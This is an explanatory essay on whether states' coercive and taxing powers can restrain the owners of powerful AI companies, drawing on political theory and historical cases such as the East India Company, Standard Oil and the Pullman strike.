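# State coercive and taxing power as a check on private AI owners

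## The claim that armies, courts and taxes can check AI owners

Coercive power is a state's ability to compel people by law and force, through armies, police, courts, licences, seizures and bans. Taxing power is its ability to take part of private income or wealth by law. Both come up in debates about artificial intelligence because a growing share of income may go to AI owners, meaning the founders, shareholders and executives who control the companies that build and run the most capable AI systems. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a survey of the dangers that researchers associate with AI, lists concentration of power among the "systemic" risks, which arise from the way AI fits into society and can occur without any one person intending them. The worry is that owners who accumulate enough wealth could use it to gain political control.

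One argument that states can check AI owners is that income can shift to a few companies within years without giving them control of soldiers, courts or taxation. Whether the argument holds depends on how the people who have these powers would use them, and on whose behalf.

### How rulers came to hold force and revenue

The standard definition of the state comes from the German sociologist Max Weber's lecture *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), which defines it as a group of people who successfully claim "the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" inside their own borders. Private people may still use force, as a security guard does, but only as far as the state permits. Because the claim must be successful, a government that cannot enforce it is not a state under this definition.

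Weber also described how the monopoly came about. People once held armies, tax collection and administration in their own right, and the modern state began when a monarch took these from them. Weber compared this to capitalist firms separating craftsmen from their tools. A modern officer does not own the artillery and a modern tax clerk does not own the files, so neither can easily take control of a piece of the state.

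That contest took centuries. Tilly (1985), in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, traces it through England and France. In England, the Tudors broke up the lords' armed retinues and razed their fortresses. In France, Cardinal Richelieu was declaring a royal monopoly of force by the later 1620s, but the crown needed another half-century to make it real. Kings had depended on the armed lords to fight their wars, even though the same lords were their likeliest rivals. So they used tax exemptions, honorific offices and claims on the treasury to buy off many of the lords they could not crush. This history is relevant to AI because European rulers disarmed the great magnates but, in many cases, kept them rich.

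Taxation grew out of the same process. Tilly compares it to a protection racket, in which someone creates a danger and then charges people for protection from it. He borrows an example from the economic historian Frederic Lane. A prince who can hold off enemies and keep his subjects in line for 50 million pounds, but who collects 75 million, keeps 25 million as tribute. A merchant who pays 10 pounds for protection that costs his foreign competitors 15 gains 5 pounds from having an efficient prince. The size of the tribute depends on who in effect owns the government. Citizens would want it small. A monarch would want it as large as possible, and officials who ran the state for themselves would raise their own wages and then extract tribute on top. Tilly adds a dominant class to Lane's list of owners, which would set both tribute and protection to suit its own business. He admits that his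 essay offers "few illustrations and no evidence worthy of the name", so it is better read as a way of sorting cases than as proof.

A ruler with this much force can gain more by taxing people than by taking everything they have. The economist Mancur Olson explained why using the example of Feng Yu-hsiang, a warlord in 1920s China. Feng taxed his territory heavily, yet most of its people seem to have preferred him to the roving bandits he suppressed. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson 1993) calls such a ruler a stationary bandit. A roving bandit takes all he can carry, but a stationary bandit does better by taking a regular share, because people who keep the rest go on producing. He also gains by protecting them and providing public goods that raise their taxable income.

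The autocrat in Olson's model raises taxes until any further increase would bring in less money. Suppose he reaches that point at a rate of one third. The last dollar he collects then shrinks the national income by three dollars. His share of that loss is one dollar, so he breaks even. Now suppose a democratic majority sets the rate and earns another third of the national income in the market. It would lose two dollars to collect the same one, so it stops at a lower rate. Olson can explain the difference by self-interest alone, because the majority bears more of the loss the tax causes.

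His argument also implies that a ruler who expects a short tenure gains by seizing any asset, including a company, that is worth more now than the tax it would yield during that tenure. If we ignore interest and the effect of seizure on other people's willingness to invest, a factory worth 100 that pays 10 a year in tax shows the difference. A ruler who expects to last three years can collect 30 by waiting or 100 by confiscating the factory, while one who expects to last twenty years can collect 200 by leaving it alone. An autocrat may promise not to seize assets, but no court in his country can enforce that promise.

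Olson thought that people were much better off under a settled ruler, or "stationary bandit", than under anarchy, even if the ruler taxed them heavily. *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, questions this on the grounds that actual stationary bandits such as Stalin and Mao did not behave like profit-maximizers. In *A Model of a Predatory State*, Moselle and Polak assume a self-interested ruler and still find that a predatory state can leave people with less output and lower welfare than anarchy would. The state may supply irrigation or protection and then raise taxes by more than these are worth to the people who pay. Their model also allows corrupt deals between rulers and bandits that raise revenue but harm everyone outside the deal. A ruler could make the same kind of deal with a company.

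The political scientist Margaret Levi also assumes that rulers want as much revenue as they can get. In her model, as Monson (2007) summarizes it in *Rule and Revenue in Egypt and Rome*, rulers are limited by their bargaining power, the cost of measuring and collecting taxes, and how heavily they discount the future. Rome's civil wars are an extreme example of discounting the future. After Caesar's murder, Cassius and Brutus reportedly took ten years' worth of taxes from the province of Asia in a single year, and Mark Antony then extracted another nine years' worth to fight Octavian.

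### The argument and what it needs

The counterweight claim is the optimistic position that coercive and taxing power keep AI owners from turning economic power into political control, or at least delay it. The argument starts from the fact that governments hold these powers no matter who earns the income, and that the owners' wealth itself depends on the state, because shares, patents and contracts are worth little where no court will enforce them. Olson says that without government there is no private property. Officials also have motives to act, since they want revenue, dislike rivals and, in democracies, want votes. On this view, they will therefore restrain owners who grow too strong.

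The history above is good evidence that states hold coercive and taxing powers, but much weaker evidence that they will use them against the rich, since the kings Tilly describes often preferred to pay. States would use these powers against the rich only if four conditions held.

To check AI owners, a state must be able to reach them and their assets. *A positive theory of the predatory state* distinguishes captive assets, which a state can easily take, from fugitive ones, which can escape or hide. An AI company's data centres are captive because they are enormous buildings tied to a power supply. Its trained model and best engineers are more fugitive, since the model fits on a few disks and the engineers can move abroad. The owners can escape the state's reach if they copy their models to foreign servers and leave the country before a court can act. But the government's position can also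 improve over time, because an investor may lose bargaining power once its capital is sunk in a country, an idea known as the obsolescing bargain.

The government must also have the capacity to act, which requires knowing enough about the companies and being able to withstand the consequences of moving against them. It lacks that capacity if the tax office cannot tell how much profit a company made in the country, or if shutting the company down would also stop the government's own payments. Republican Rome sold the right to collect taxes to private contractors, who paid in advance and bore the risk of a shortfall. Levi attributes this arrangement to collection costs, specifically the cost of measuring and monitoring a growing empire. Monson finds this explanation less convincing than her point about short horizons. The early emperors faced the same difficulties with a similarly small bureaucracy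 but relied on contractors less, so what looks like incapacity may be partly a choice.

Officials may also be unwilling to use the powers they have, as when a minister drops an investigation because the company is paying for the party's campaign. Weber described this in the United States of his day, where party bosses took money from financial magnates who would never have entrusted it to anyone who had to account for it in public. Olson's arithmetic shows why the magnates would find this worthwhile. A lobby whose members earn 1% of the national income bears only 1% of the damage its favours do, so it has reason to keep asking for them until the damage is a hundred times what it gains. Even without bribes or donations, governments may hold back from taxing owners because they depend on those owners' investment for jobs and revenue (the structural dependence on capital).

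The last condition is accountability, which means that citizens control what the state gains. It fails if a ruler takes over an AI company and spends its profits on his own bodyguard. Where accountability has existed, rulers have mostly granted it under pressure. Tilly argues that when ordinary people in Europe resisted war taxes and conscription hard enough, authorities conceded rights, representative bodies and courts of appeal. These people had what can be called citizen leverage, the influence people have because rulers and firms need their work, taxes, votes or military service.

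The source of a state's revenue therefore matters as well as the amount. *Collective Action in the Evolution of Pre-Modern States* (Blanton and Fargher, 2009) sets out the prediction that follows from Levi's work. Rulers who depend on taxes from a broad public have to bargain with it, and should provide more public goods and accept more control. Rulers who live off their own estates, conquests or trade monopolies have less need to bargain and should be less accountable. The book covers pre-modern states, and a modern corporate tax is different from income from a ruler's own property. But a treasury that drew most of its income from three or four AI companies would be closer to that case than to one funded by taxes on millions of wages. Some writers argue that AI could also remove the need for citizens' labour and military service.

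A state with the reach, capacity and will to beat an AI owner may still leave everyone else no better off. Suppose an AI company earns 100 billion a year and pays 20 billion in tax. The president has its founder arrested for fraud, a court awards the shares to a state holding company, and the president appoints old friends to run it. The government now receives the full 100 billion and spends the extra 80 billion on the security service and the friends' salaries. No one's taxes fall and no hospital opens. At the next budget the president depends less on ordinary taxpayers, and the founder, who might have financed the opposition, is in prison. Citizens have gained nothing from the state's victory and may well have lost something.

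### What may come of a contest between state and owners

In the most modest success for the counterweight claim, lawsuits, taxes or licensing rules delay AI owners for some years but don't stop them from eventually gaining political control. The delay could be very valuable if citizens used it to build better institutions, but would otherwise achieve very little.

Expropriation is the taking of private property by the state, with or without fair payment. Nationalization is the transfer of a company or industry to state ownership, usually by law and often with compensation. The two overlap, but either can happen without the other. A government can nationalize a company by buying it from willing sellers, which expropriates nobody. If a ruler confiscates a company and gives it to a relative, its owners have been expropriated but the company remains in private hands.

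Under soft nationalization, a company stays privately owned, but officials gain an increasing say over it through contracts, reviews, licences and orders. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) places formal seizure at the far end of a continuum and sketches how the United States might move along it. Companies would begin by reporting large training runs and submitting models for testing. Officials would then gain a say over which models a company may release and to whom. Classified development work, secure facilities and government priority over computing capacity would follow. Outright takeover would become a serious option only if all this failed, or in a crisis. The article judges that soft nationalization is already under way in America and that formal nationalization is not close. Its forecast of the later stages is informed guesswork, but it usefully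 points out that in the early stages officials can acquire a good deal of control without anyone voting on public ownership.

In state-firm fusion, officials and owners share income, staff and aims, so neither checks the other. Late republican Rome came close to this. Its tax contractors had formed associations whose wealthy investors increasingly overlapped with the political elite, and Monson notes that provincial governors were repeatedly implicated in colluding with the contractors. The people of the provinces, who paid the taxes, had little say over either the officials or the contractors.

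Capture occurs when the state uses its power on behalf of the owners it is meant to restrain. For example, a captured regulator might write safety rules that only the largest AI company can afford to meet.

Soft nationalization, fusion and capture can be hard to tell apart from outside. A secret contract that pays an AI company well and gives the defence ministry first use of its models could fit any of the three. To know which, one would have to find out whether the ministry and the company could each refuse the other.

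### The present scale

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, gives some sense of how fast private AI wealth has grown. The company figures below come from the business news site Nairametrics (2026), which relies on a Bloomberg report for the November round. The two government figures are round numbers meant only to show orders of magnitude.

| Measure | Amount | Kind of quantity |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's valuation, March 2026 | $852 billion | Stock |
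| OpenAI's valuation, November 2026 | $1.25 trillion | Stock |
| Money raised by OpenAI, March 2026 | $122 billion | One-off payment |
| Money raised by OpenAI, first part of the November 2026 round | about $11 billion | One-off payment |
| US federal revenue | roughly $5 trillion a year | Flow |
| US defence budget | roughly $1 trillion a year | Flow |

The table's figure for OpenAI is a valuation, the price of all its shares at one moment, worked out from the price of the few that changed hands. It does not make OpenAI "bigger" than the American military in any sense relevant here. In November investors paid about $11 billion for less than 1% of the total, and the price of that sale was used to value the rest. The owners could not turn the whole $1.25 trillion into cash, because trying to sell it all would drive the price down. The valuation can also change quickly. According to Nairametrics,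 OpenAI had first hoped to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and lowered its target as investors grew more doubtful about spending on AI infrastructure.

A company's yearly sales are a fairer match than its valuation for a government's yearly revenue, because both are flows. Even so, a company has to pay its costs out of sales, and most federal revenue is already committed to pensions, health care, interest and similar spending. Matching the state's budget also would not give a private owner command over force, since the defence budget pays people who are legally bound to obey orders, and an owner with the same trillion dollars could not lawfully raise an army. Money may still buy influence over those who give the orders, and so affect the state's will to act, but comparing dollar amounts doesn't measure that influence. The valuation also reflects what investors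 expect of the state, since they would not have paid a price that makes OpenAI worth $1.25 trillion if they had expected the government to seize it or tax away its profits.

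## The East India Company and the British state, 1757–1874

The English East India Company is a hard test of the counterweight claim because its owners had coercive and taxing power of their own. Modern companies cannot lawfully raise an army, but some chartered companies could. A chartered company was a business that a ruler created by written grant, usually with a monopoly of some trade and often with powers to govern the places where it traded. The East India Company, which Elizabeth I chartered on the last day of 1600, was the most powerful of them. At its height it commanded about 260,000 soldiers, at times twice as many as the British army, and taxed tens of millions of people. The British state took from 1767 to 1858 to subdue it.

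### How traders came to hold an army and a treasury

Elizabeth I gave a group of London merchants a fifteen-year monopoly of English trade beyond the Cape of Good Hope. Later charters gave their company powers of government, as Courtenay Ilbert's legal history *Government of India* (1915) records. In 1661 Charles II let the company send warships and troops to defend its trading posts, judge everyone who lived under it, and make war or peace with non-Christian peoples where it traded. He granted it Bombay for £10 a year in 1669 and allowed it to coin money there in 1677. A charter of 1683 let it raise armies and impose martial law. The king kept sovereignty over the forts and could still make war or peace himself whenever he chose, so in Weber's terms the company used force by the state's permission.

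The historian Philip Stern argues in *The Company-State* (2011) that the company was already a government in the seventeenth century, with its own courts, taxes and subjects. In the more familiar account, its merchants became rulers after 1757. If Stern is right, Parliament later faced something closer to a rival government with lawful rights than a business that had exceeded its licence. That would help to explain why ministers acted so cautiously.

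For a long time Indian rulers kept the company in check. It lost a war against the Mughal empire in the 1680s, and its envoys had to prostrate themselves before the emperor and pay a large indemnity. It started its Indian army only in 1748, when it raised a small force of sepoys (Indian soldiers with European training and equipment) for a war against France. By then the empire was breaking up, and the nawab, or governor, of Bengal, one of its richest provinces, ruled almost independently.

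In June 1757 Robert Clive defeated the nawab at Plassey with roughly 800 European soldiers and 2,200 sepoys. He won mainly because he had conspired with the nawab's commander, Mir Jafar, whom the company then put on the throne. *The Corporation That Changed the World*, Robins's critical history of the company as a business, describes Plassey as its most successful deal. The company made £2.5 million and Clive made £234,000. Over the next eight years the company installed one nawab after another, and its officers collected large presents each time.

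A second victory, at Buxar in 1764, left the Mughal emperor unable to refuse Clive's demands. In August 1765 the emperor granted the company the diwani, the right to collect the revenues of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, in return for a yearly tribute of about £325,000. Clive expected a net gain of about £1.65 million a year, more than the company's entire exports from Asia, which had been worth about £1 million. According to Robins, the company's revenue from the grant rose to £2.5 million within two years, from £606,000 collected in the year before it. The company used the surplus to buy Bengal cloth and Chinese tea to sell in London, so Bengal's taxpayers were paying for goods that enriched the company's shareholders.

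The surplus came to £4 million over six years, about two fifths of what Clive had promised. Military costs were a large part of the reason. By 1770–71 the company's military and commercial spending in Bengal had reached £3.2 million, one and a half times its revenue there.

### The Treasury asks for a share

News of the diwani reached London in April 1766, and the shareholders wanted the money at once. Their assembly, the Court of Proprietors, elected the 24 directors and could overrule them. It raised the dividend from 6% to 10% that September against the directors' wishes, and voted for 12.5% the following May.

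The government, which had heavy war debts, wanted a share too. *The British Enlightenment and Ideas of Empire in India 1756-1773* (2005) describes how ministers tried in 1767 to assert a right to the revenues of Bengal and failed. They settled for £400,000 a year, and in return the company kept its territories and their revenues for two years. Parliament also capped the dividend at 10% and made new shareholders wait six months before they could vote. The directors had lost some income and their freedom over the dividend, but they still ran the army, made the appointments and governed Bengal.

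The settlement gave the Treasury a stake in heavy taxation of Bengal. Parliament renewed it in 1769 for five years. The new terms allowed a dividend of up to 12.5% but cut the state's £400,000 payment if the dividend fell below 10%, so ministers who wanted the full payment had reason to hope that shareholders did well. This was a mild form of state-firm fusion, and it came before the state had any real say in how the company governed.

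In 1769 the rains failed in Bengal, and by 1770 its people were starving. The company kept collecting the land tax and even raised it, while some of its employees bought up rice and sold it at famine prices. Warren Hastings, who became governor of Bengal in 1772, thought 10 million people had died, perhaps a third of the population. The historian Rajat Datta puts the toll nearer 1.2 million. In March 1771 the shareholders again voted themselves a dividend of 12.5%.

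The famine caused outrage in London, but Parliament imposed major reforms only after the company ran out of money. A banking panic in June 1772 exposed how much the company owed. It had more than £1.5 million outstanding in bills of exchange, many of which its own employees had taken in India to send their private fortunes home. It also owed the Bank of England £300,000 and the government nearly £1 million in taxes. By August the directors were secretly telling ministers that they needed at least another £1 million.

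### From the Regulating Act to the Board of Control

Lord North, the prime minister, now had leverage over the company that earlier ministers had lacked. In 1773 Parliament lent it £1.4 million at 4% and suspended the £400,000 payment until the company repaid the loan. In return, the company had to limit its dividend to 6% and submit its accounts to the Treasury every six months.

The Regulating Act of the same year dealt with the government of India. According to its preamble, reproduced in Fordham University's *An Act For Establishing Certain Regulations For The Better Management*, abuses in the company had injured "the public credit". The Act placed Bengal under a governor-general and four councillors, whom Parliament named for the first five years, and gave them control over war and treaties in the company's other Indian provinces. It created a supreme court in Calcutta with Crown-appointed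 judges. It banned officials from taking presents, forbade senior officials to trade for themselves, and set the governor-general's salary at a lavish £25,000 a year. The directors had to send the government copies of their Indian correspondence on revenue, war and administration.

Under the Regulating Act of 1773, the company's directors still gave the orders, and they would regain control of senior appointments after five years. The House of Commons had resolved that May that conquests belonged to the state, yet the Act did not settle who was sovereign in Bengal. Milestone Documents' *British Regulating Act* treats the law as a compromise, because Lord North agreed with the parliamentary investigators but was also influenced by members with large stakes in the company. The Tea Act, also passed in 1773, helped the company sell its surplus tea in the American colonies on favourable terms,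 and colonists threw a shipment of it into Boston harbour that December. It was a plain case of capture, since Parliament used its power over trade and taxes in America on the company's behalf even while restraining the company in India.

The new arrangements in Calcutta soon broke down. Three of the four councillors outvoted Hastings, the first governor-general, until one of them died. The royal supreme court and the Company's council disagreed about who came under the court's authority. When a sheriff tried to serve the court's writ on a landholder at Cossijurah, the council sent sepoys from the Company's own army, who drove him and his officers away. The authorities in London did not disapprove, and in 1781 Parliament sided with the council on nearly every point in dispute.

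The shareholders could be just as defiant. In 1782 the Commons called for Hastings's recall and the directors agreed, but the shareholders' Court of Proprietors kept him in office. By then Parliament had received two hostile reports on Indian government and Britain was losing its American colonies, so it was easy to argue for a stronger law.

Charles James Fox, a leading minister in the coalition that took office in 1783, proposed transferring almost all of the East India Company's powers to seven commissioners, who would replace its directors and shareholders' court. The commissioners would govern the territories, control the revenues, and appoint or dismiss anyone in the company's service, while nine assistants managed its trade. Opponents objected that the bill named the commissioners and made them almost impossible to remove for four years. Posts in India could make a man rich, so the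 party that controlled appointments could reward its supporters during that time even if it lost office. The Commons passed the bill by large majorities, but George III intervened to have the House of Lords defeat it and then dismissed the government.

The critics had obvious partisan motives, but the danger they identified was real. Fox's commissioners would have checked the owners by giving a political faction power it could have used to entrench itself in Britain. This is a problem of accountability, the last of the four conditions on which the counterweight claim depends.

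William Pitt, who had attacked Fox's bill, became prime minister and passed his own India Act in 1784. It created a Board of Control of six privy councillors, including the Chancellor of the Exchequer and a secretary of state. The Board could read all the company's papers and rewrite the directors' despatches on government, war and revenue. It could also send secret orders through a committee of up to three directors, who were forbidden to tell the other directors. The Crown could now recall any official in India, and the shareholders could no longer reverse a directors' decision that the Board had approved.

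Pitt left the directors their trade and, above all, their right to make appointments, so he avoided the charge that had ruined Fox. The result was soft nationalization. Shareholders still owned the company and directors still signed the letters to India, but a minister could dictate the contents of those letters on any question of government.

The Act also declared that schemes of conquest in India were "repugnant to the wish, the honour, and policy of this nation". But over the following decades the company conquered or brought under treaty most of the subcontinent. Its army, about 30,000 strong around 1770, grew more than eightfold. Ministers had gained control of the company's force, and they used it extensively.

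### Losing the trade, then the government

Parliament ended the company's monopolies in two stages. By 1813 merchants and manufacturers outside London were petitioning to enter a trade that the company's charter reserved to the capital. Parliament opened trade with India to them but let the company keep its monopolies on tea and on trade with China. In 1833 it ended these too and ordered the company to wind up its commercial business. The directors continued to administer India as the Crown's agents, under the Board's orders.

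An act of 1853 weakened the directors further. It gave Crown nominees six of the eighteen seats on a smaller board and replaced the directors' choice of recruits for the Indian civil service with competitive examinations. Neither side in the 1783 dispute over patronage now controlled these appointments.

In 1857 sepoys in the company's Bengal army mutinied, and the mutiny grew into a wide uprising against British rule. The company needed the Crown's troops to suppress it. Parliament responded in 1858 by abolishing the company's rule and giving the powers of the directors and the Board to a single minister, the Secretary of State for India. The armies also passed to the Crown, but many of the company's European soldiers protested that no one had asked for their consent or offered them a new enlistment bounty, and about 10,000 took their discharge. The company did little more than pay dividends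 until June 1874, when the government redeemed the last of its shares.

### Why it took so long

The state had little trouble reaching the company. Its directors, records and warehouses were all in London, and it could not lawfully trade without a charter from the Crown or Parliament. But news from Bengal took six months or more to arrive by ship. Word of Plassey and word of the diwani each took eight months. Even the directors struggled to control their men at that distance. In 1765 Clive and his senior colleagues set up a private monopoly in salt, betel nut and tobacco and allotted themselves the shares. The directors forbade it when they found out in 1766, but the Calcutta council did not wind it up until September 1768.

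Ministers knew less than the directors and had no officials of their own in Bengal until 1774. *From Ledger to Budget*, a study of British fiscal imperialism, finds that the company's bookkeeping was quite advanced for its time but not very reliable as a general balance sheet. The state therefore bargained in 1767 and 1769 for a share of profits that were largely imaginary. H. V. Bowen's *Revenue and Reform* (1991) attributes much of the delay to such limits. In his account, ministers wanted revenue, turned to Indian business when a crisis forced them to, and had neither the expertise nor much desire to govern Bengal themselves.

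Many of the people who would have had to act against the company also had money at stake. This went back at least to the 1680s, when the company's leader, Josiah Child, persuaded James II to become a shareholder. Child later paid large bribes to keep out a rival company. By the 1760s, men who had grown rich in India were buying seats in Parliament. Clive, himself an MP, also fought for control of the company from within. When the directors stopped paying him about £30,000 a year from land in Bengal, he split his stock into £500 blocks and handed them out to create more than 220 extra voters. In 1764 the shareholders restored the income for ten years.

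Such interests could influence even a politician like Edmund Burke, who was not simply an agent of the company. His relatives had speculated in its shares, and the crash of 1769 put his new country estate at risk. According to Robins, he spent the next few years defending the company's chartered rights against Parliament. By the early 1780s he had become its fiercest critic and was writing some of the reports against it.

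William Dalrymple's *The Anarchy* (2019) gives such ties much more weight than Bowen does, and presents the company as a warning about corporations that acquire political influence. The events of 1773 fit his reading well, but those of 1767 fit Bowen's better, because ministers had the company at a disadvantage and asked mainly for cash. In 1783 the company lobbied hard against Fox, but the king's intervention was decisive, and it owed as much to fear of Fox's party as to loyalty to shareholders.

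The Treasury's need for money also held ministers back. Rulers had long used the company as a source of funds. In 1654 Oliver Cromwell won it £85,000 in compensation from the Dutch, then promptly borrowed £50,000 of it for the state. The £400,000 a year that Parliament extracted from the company from 1767 was only a few per cent of British public revenue, but it was welcome to a government in debt. By 1772 the company's creditors included the Treasury and the Bank of England, and letting it fail would have hurt both. This was a concentrated form of structural dependence on capital, since the state depended on a single firm rather than a whole class of investors.

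The Dutch East India Company ended much more quickly. The Dutch Republic chartered it in 1602 with similar powers to keep troops, build forts and make treaties. Losses in a war with Britain from 1780 to 1784 left it dependent on public support. In 1795 a French invasion brought down the republic, whose ruling families had supplied many of the company's directors. The new government replaced the directors in 1796, took over the company's debts and possessions, and let its charter expire at the end of 1799. The British company had also been insolvent, in 1772, but the politicians who protected it remained in power.

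State ownership did not free the people the Dutch company had ruled. From 1830 the Dutch government made villagers in Java grow export crops and used the profits to support its budget at home.

### Who gained from the state's victory

Britain nationalized the East India Company with generous compensation for its shareholders, at the expense of Indian taxpayers. When Parliament closed the company's commercial business in 1833, it guaranteed shareholders a dividend of 10.5% on £6 million of stock, or £630,000 a year, and charged it to the revenues of India. The 1858 Act kept this charge and put the company's debts on Indian revenue as well. Over forty years the guaranteed dividend came to about £25 million. In 1874 the government redeemed the stock at £200 for every £100 of nominal value, mostly in exchange for government bonds.

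Britain gained an empire and the army that held it. The gains for ordinary people in Britain, most of whom could not vote before 1858, are harder to identify. But they avoided what Fox's opponents had warned of, one party controlling every post in India.

Taxpayers in Bengal had no vote in the Court of Proprietors or in Parliament. For a few years, the supreme court in Calcutta gave some of them a remedy. In the Patna case, an Indian plaintiff won heavy damages against company officers for their actions as judges. The Act of 1781 ended such suits, ordered the defendants' release from prison once the council had guaranteed the damages, and barred the court from all revenue matters. Parliament was increasing its own control over the company during these years, but it removed one of the few means by which the company's subjects could hold its officers to account.

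Indians had some leverage as soldiers, since the company could not rule without sepoys. The mutiny of 1857 led to the end of company rule, but Indians gained no say over the government that replaced it. Famines continued under the Crown. Cornelius Walford, working during the famine of 1877, estimated that it killed 10 million people. He counted 34 famines in 120 years of British rule and only 17 in the previous two thousand years. The comparison is weak because records of earlier famines are so incomplete. But during the famines under the Crown, officials answered to a minister in London, and the people they taxed could not vote him out.

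## American industrial trusts, 1882–1920

The owners of America's largest industrial companies had no soldiers or tax collectors of their own, and the officials who governed them had to win elections. The counterweight claim should therefore be more likely to hold here than for the East India Company. But in the 1890s federal troops and judges did more to protect these owners from their workers than to restrain the owners. The government broke up Standard Oil, the most notorious of the companies, only in 1911, some thirty years after it came to dominate its industry. Congress did not tax profits heavily until the First World War.

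### How Standard Oil used a trust

John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil refined crude petroleum, mostly into kerosene for lamps. Lamoreaux (2019), in *The Problem of Bigness*, reports that its share of the American industry rose from about 4% to 90% during the 1870s. She attributes this more to secret railroad discounts than to efficiency. In 1872 several railroads and leading refiners planned a scheme to give the refiners a discount on their own shipments and a payment on their rivals' shipments. Oil producers forced the railroads to abandon the scheme within months, but by then Rockefeller had used the threat of it to make most other refiners in Cleveland sell to him, often at prices they considered too low.

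The libertarian Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil* objects that the scheme never took effect and that railroads gave discounts to many large shippers, who could guarantee full trains. This is a fair defence of the discounts, but it doesn't explain why a railroad would pay one refiner for carrying another refiner's oil.

State laws generally prohibited a company from owning shares in other companies. Standard Oil's lawyers got around this with a trust, in which the shareholders of many companies handed their shares to a single board of trustees. The trustees voted all the shares, so they could run the companies as one business while each remained legally separate. The agreement of January 1882 put forty companies under nine trustees, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *The Standard Oil Company of New Jersey et al. v. The United States* (1911). Other industries copied the arrangement,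 and Americans came to call any very large company a trust.

The price of kerosene fell from about 25 cents a gallon to less than 10 during the 1870s. Standard's critics were more concerned about its treatment of competitors and the political influence its wealth might buy than about prices. Ohio's attorney general, David Watson, sued to revoke its charter, and the Republican party boss Marcus Hanna warned him that the lawsuit was "a great mistake" for a man hoping for promotion. A later attorney general said that Watson had also refused several bribes, though Lamoreaux finds this hard to substantiate.

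Ohio's attorney general, David Watson, won his case against Standard Oil in 1892, and the company obeyed the court's order to leave the trust. It then moved its legal home to New Jersey, which had begun to let companies own shares in one another, and by 1899 a holding company there controlled the same businesses. Ohio was willing to act, but Standard could escape the state's corporate law without moving its refineries.

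Federal law was harder to escape. The Sherman Act of 1890 banned both combinations "in restraint of trade" between the states and attempts to monopolize that trade. At first it did little to deter such combinations. Between 1896 and 1904, about 1,800 firms merged into nearly 160 combinations, and roughly a third of those combinations began with more than 70% of their markets.

### Federal force in the Pullman strike

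The Pullman company built railway sleeping cars and rented them, with staff, to the railroads. In the depression of 1893 it cut wages by about a third but refused to lower the rents in its company town near Chicago. Close to 3,000 workers went on strike in May 1894. The American Railway Union, led by Eugene Debs, then told its members not to handle trains with Pullman cars. By late June 40,000 men had stopped work and disrupted almost every line west of Chicago. In *The Debs Case*, Papke (2008) describes how an association of 24 railroads hired replacements and refused to uncouple the Pullman cars, which made the disruption worse and federal intervention more likely.

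The attorney general, Richard Olney, had been a railroad lawyer and was still paid by one of the association's members. He chose another railroad lawyer to lead the government's case in Chicago. On 2 July the government obtained an injunction, a court order that a judge could enforce by jailing people without a jury trial. It barred the union's officers from doing or saying almost anything to support the boycott. The next day President Grover Cleveland sent troops to Chicago over the protests of the governor of Illinois. More than 16,000 soldiers eventually took part across the country. The strike collapsed. Debs, who blamed the courts for this more than the soldiers, went to jail for six months.

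Olney learned afterwards that 3,600 railroad employees had served as special federal marshals during the strike. He complained that this made the government look like "the paid agent and instrument of capital". The description fits his own position too, and the episode comes close to capture. But Cleveland may well have intervened without pressure from the railroads, because the boycott was stopping mail and food, and Congress and most newspapers supported him. He also appointed a commission that criticized the companies and found no evidence that the union's officers had incited violence.

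The injunction rested partly on the Sherman Act. Debs's lawyers objected that Congress had passed the Act to restrain corporate monopolies, but the trial judge pointed out that it covered a combination "in the form of trust or otherwise". In *Loewe v. Lawlor* (1908), a case about a boycott of non-union hat makers, the Supreme Court confirmed that the Act applied to unions. According to Papke, American courts issued at least 4,300 injunctions against labour between 1880 and 1930. Judges used them against 15% of sympathy strikes in the 1890s and nearly half in the 1920s. Congress sharply restricted these injunctions in 1932.

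### From the sugar trust to Standard Oil

The government had much less success when it first used the Act against a monopoly. In 1892 the American Sugar Refining Company bought four Philadelphia refineries, which gave it 98% of the country's sugar refining. In January 1895 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 8–1 in *United States v. E. C. Knight Company* that the Act covered monopolies in interstate trade but not in manufacturing. Olney, who inherited the case from his predecessor, had little enthusiasm for it. The encyclopedia entry *Knight Company, E. C., United States v. 156 U.S. 1 (1895)* notes that he thought the Act rested on a false economic theory.

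Four months later the same court unanimously upheld Debs's imprisonment and took a broad view of federal power to keep commerce moving. The two rulings are legally compatible because trains, unlike refineries, cross state lines. But in practice the federal government could now jail the leader of a union that stopped the trains, while it could not undo a near-total monopoly of sugar refining.

Theodore Roosevelt, who became president in 1901, was more willing to use the law against owners. In 1902 his administration sued the Northern Securities Company, which the banker J. P. Morgan and the railroad owner James J. Hill had set up in New Jersey a few months earlier to hold the shares of two competing railroads in the north-west. In 1904 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the company was an illegal combination because it removed the competition between the two lines, and that its New Jersey charter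 did not protect it. After the ruling, holding companies, which Standard Oil had used to escape Ohio law, gave owners much less protection from federal law.

Roosevelt's government sued Standard Oil in November 1906. The company's lawyers relied partly on the sugar case, arguing that buying shares in refineries was not interstate commerce. They also said that the same people had long owned all the businesses, so there was no competition between them to restrain. A federal circuit court rejected these arguments in 1909 and ordered the company dissolved. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the order in May 1911.

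The Supreme Court's opinion in Standard Oil introduced the "rule of reason", under which the Sherman Act banned only unreasonable restraints of trade. The court presumed from the combination of so many companies that Standard meant to dominate the industry, and held that Standard's treatment of competitors made that presumption conclusive. It distinguished its earlier sugar trust case and held that Congress could reach manufacturers whose combination restrained interstate trade. It also said that judges choosing a remedy must avoid cutting off the supply of a necessary product, so the public's need for oil gave Standard some protection even though it lost.

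### What the break-up achieved

The order split Standard into 34 companies. Each shareholder received a proportionate stake in all of them, so the same people owned the new companies. Rockefeller was worth about $300 million when the court ruled and more than $900 million by the end of 1913, according to the Cato Institute. The break-up did not expropriate him, and it failed if its purpose was to reduce his personal power to spend money on politics.

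Rockefeller grew richer after the break-up, but it is less clear that the break-up was the cause. *Titan Agonistes* (Reksulak, Shughart and colleagues, 2004) found no statistically significant abnormal returns in Standard's shares around the main events in the case, and concluded that investors expected the remedy to be ineffective. That is plausible, but the lack of significant results could also mean that good and bad news offset each other or that the test was too weak to detect a change. Rockefeller's gain could also have come from demand for gasoline, which was growing quickly as car ownership spread. The price of gasoline rose from 9.5 to 17 cents a gallon between October 1911 and January 1913.

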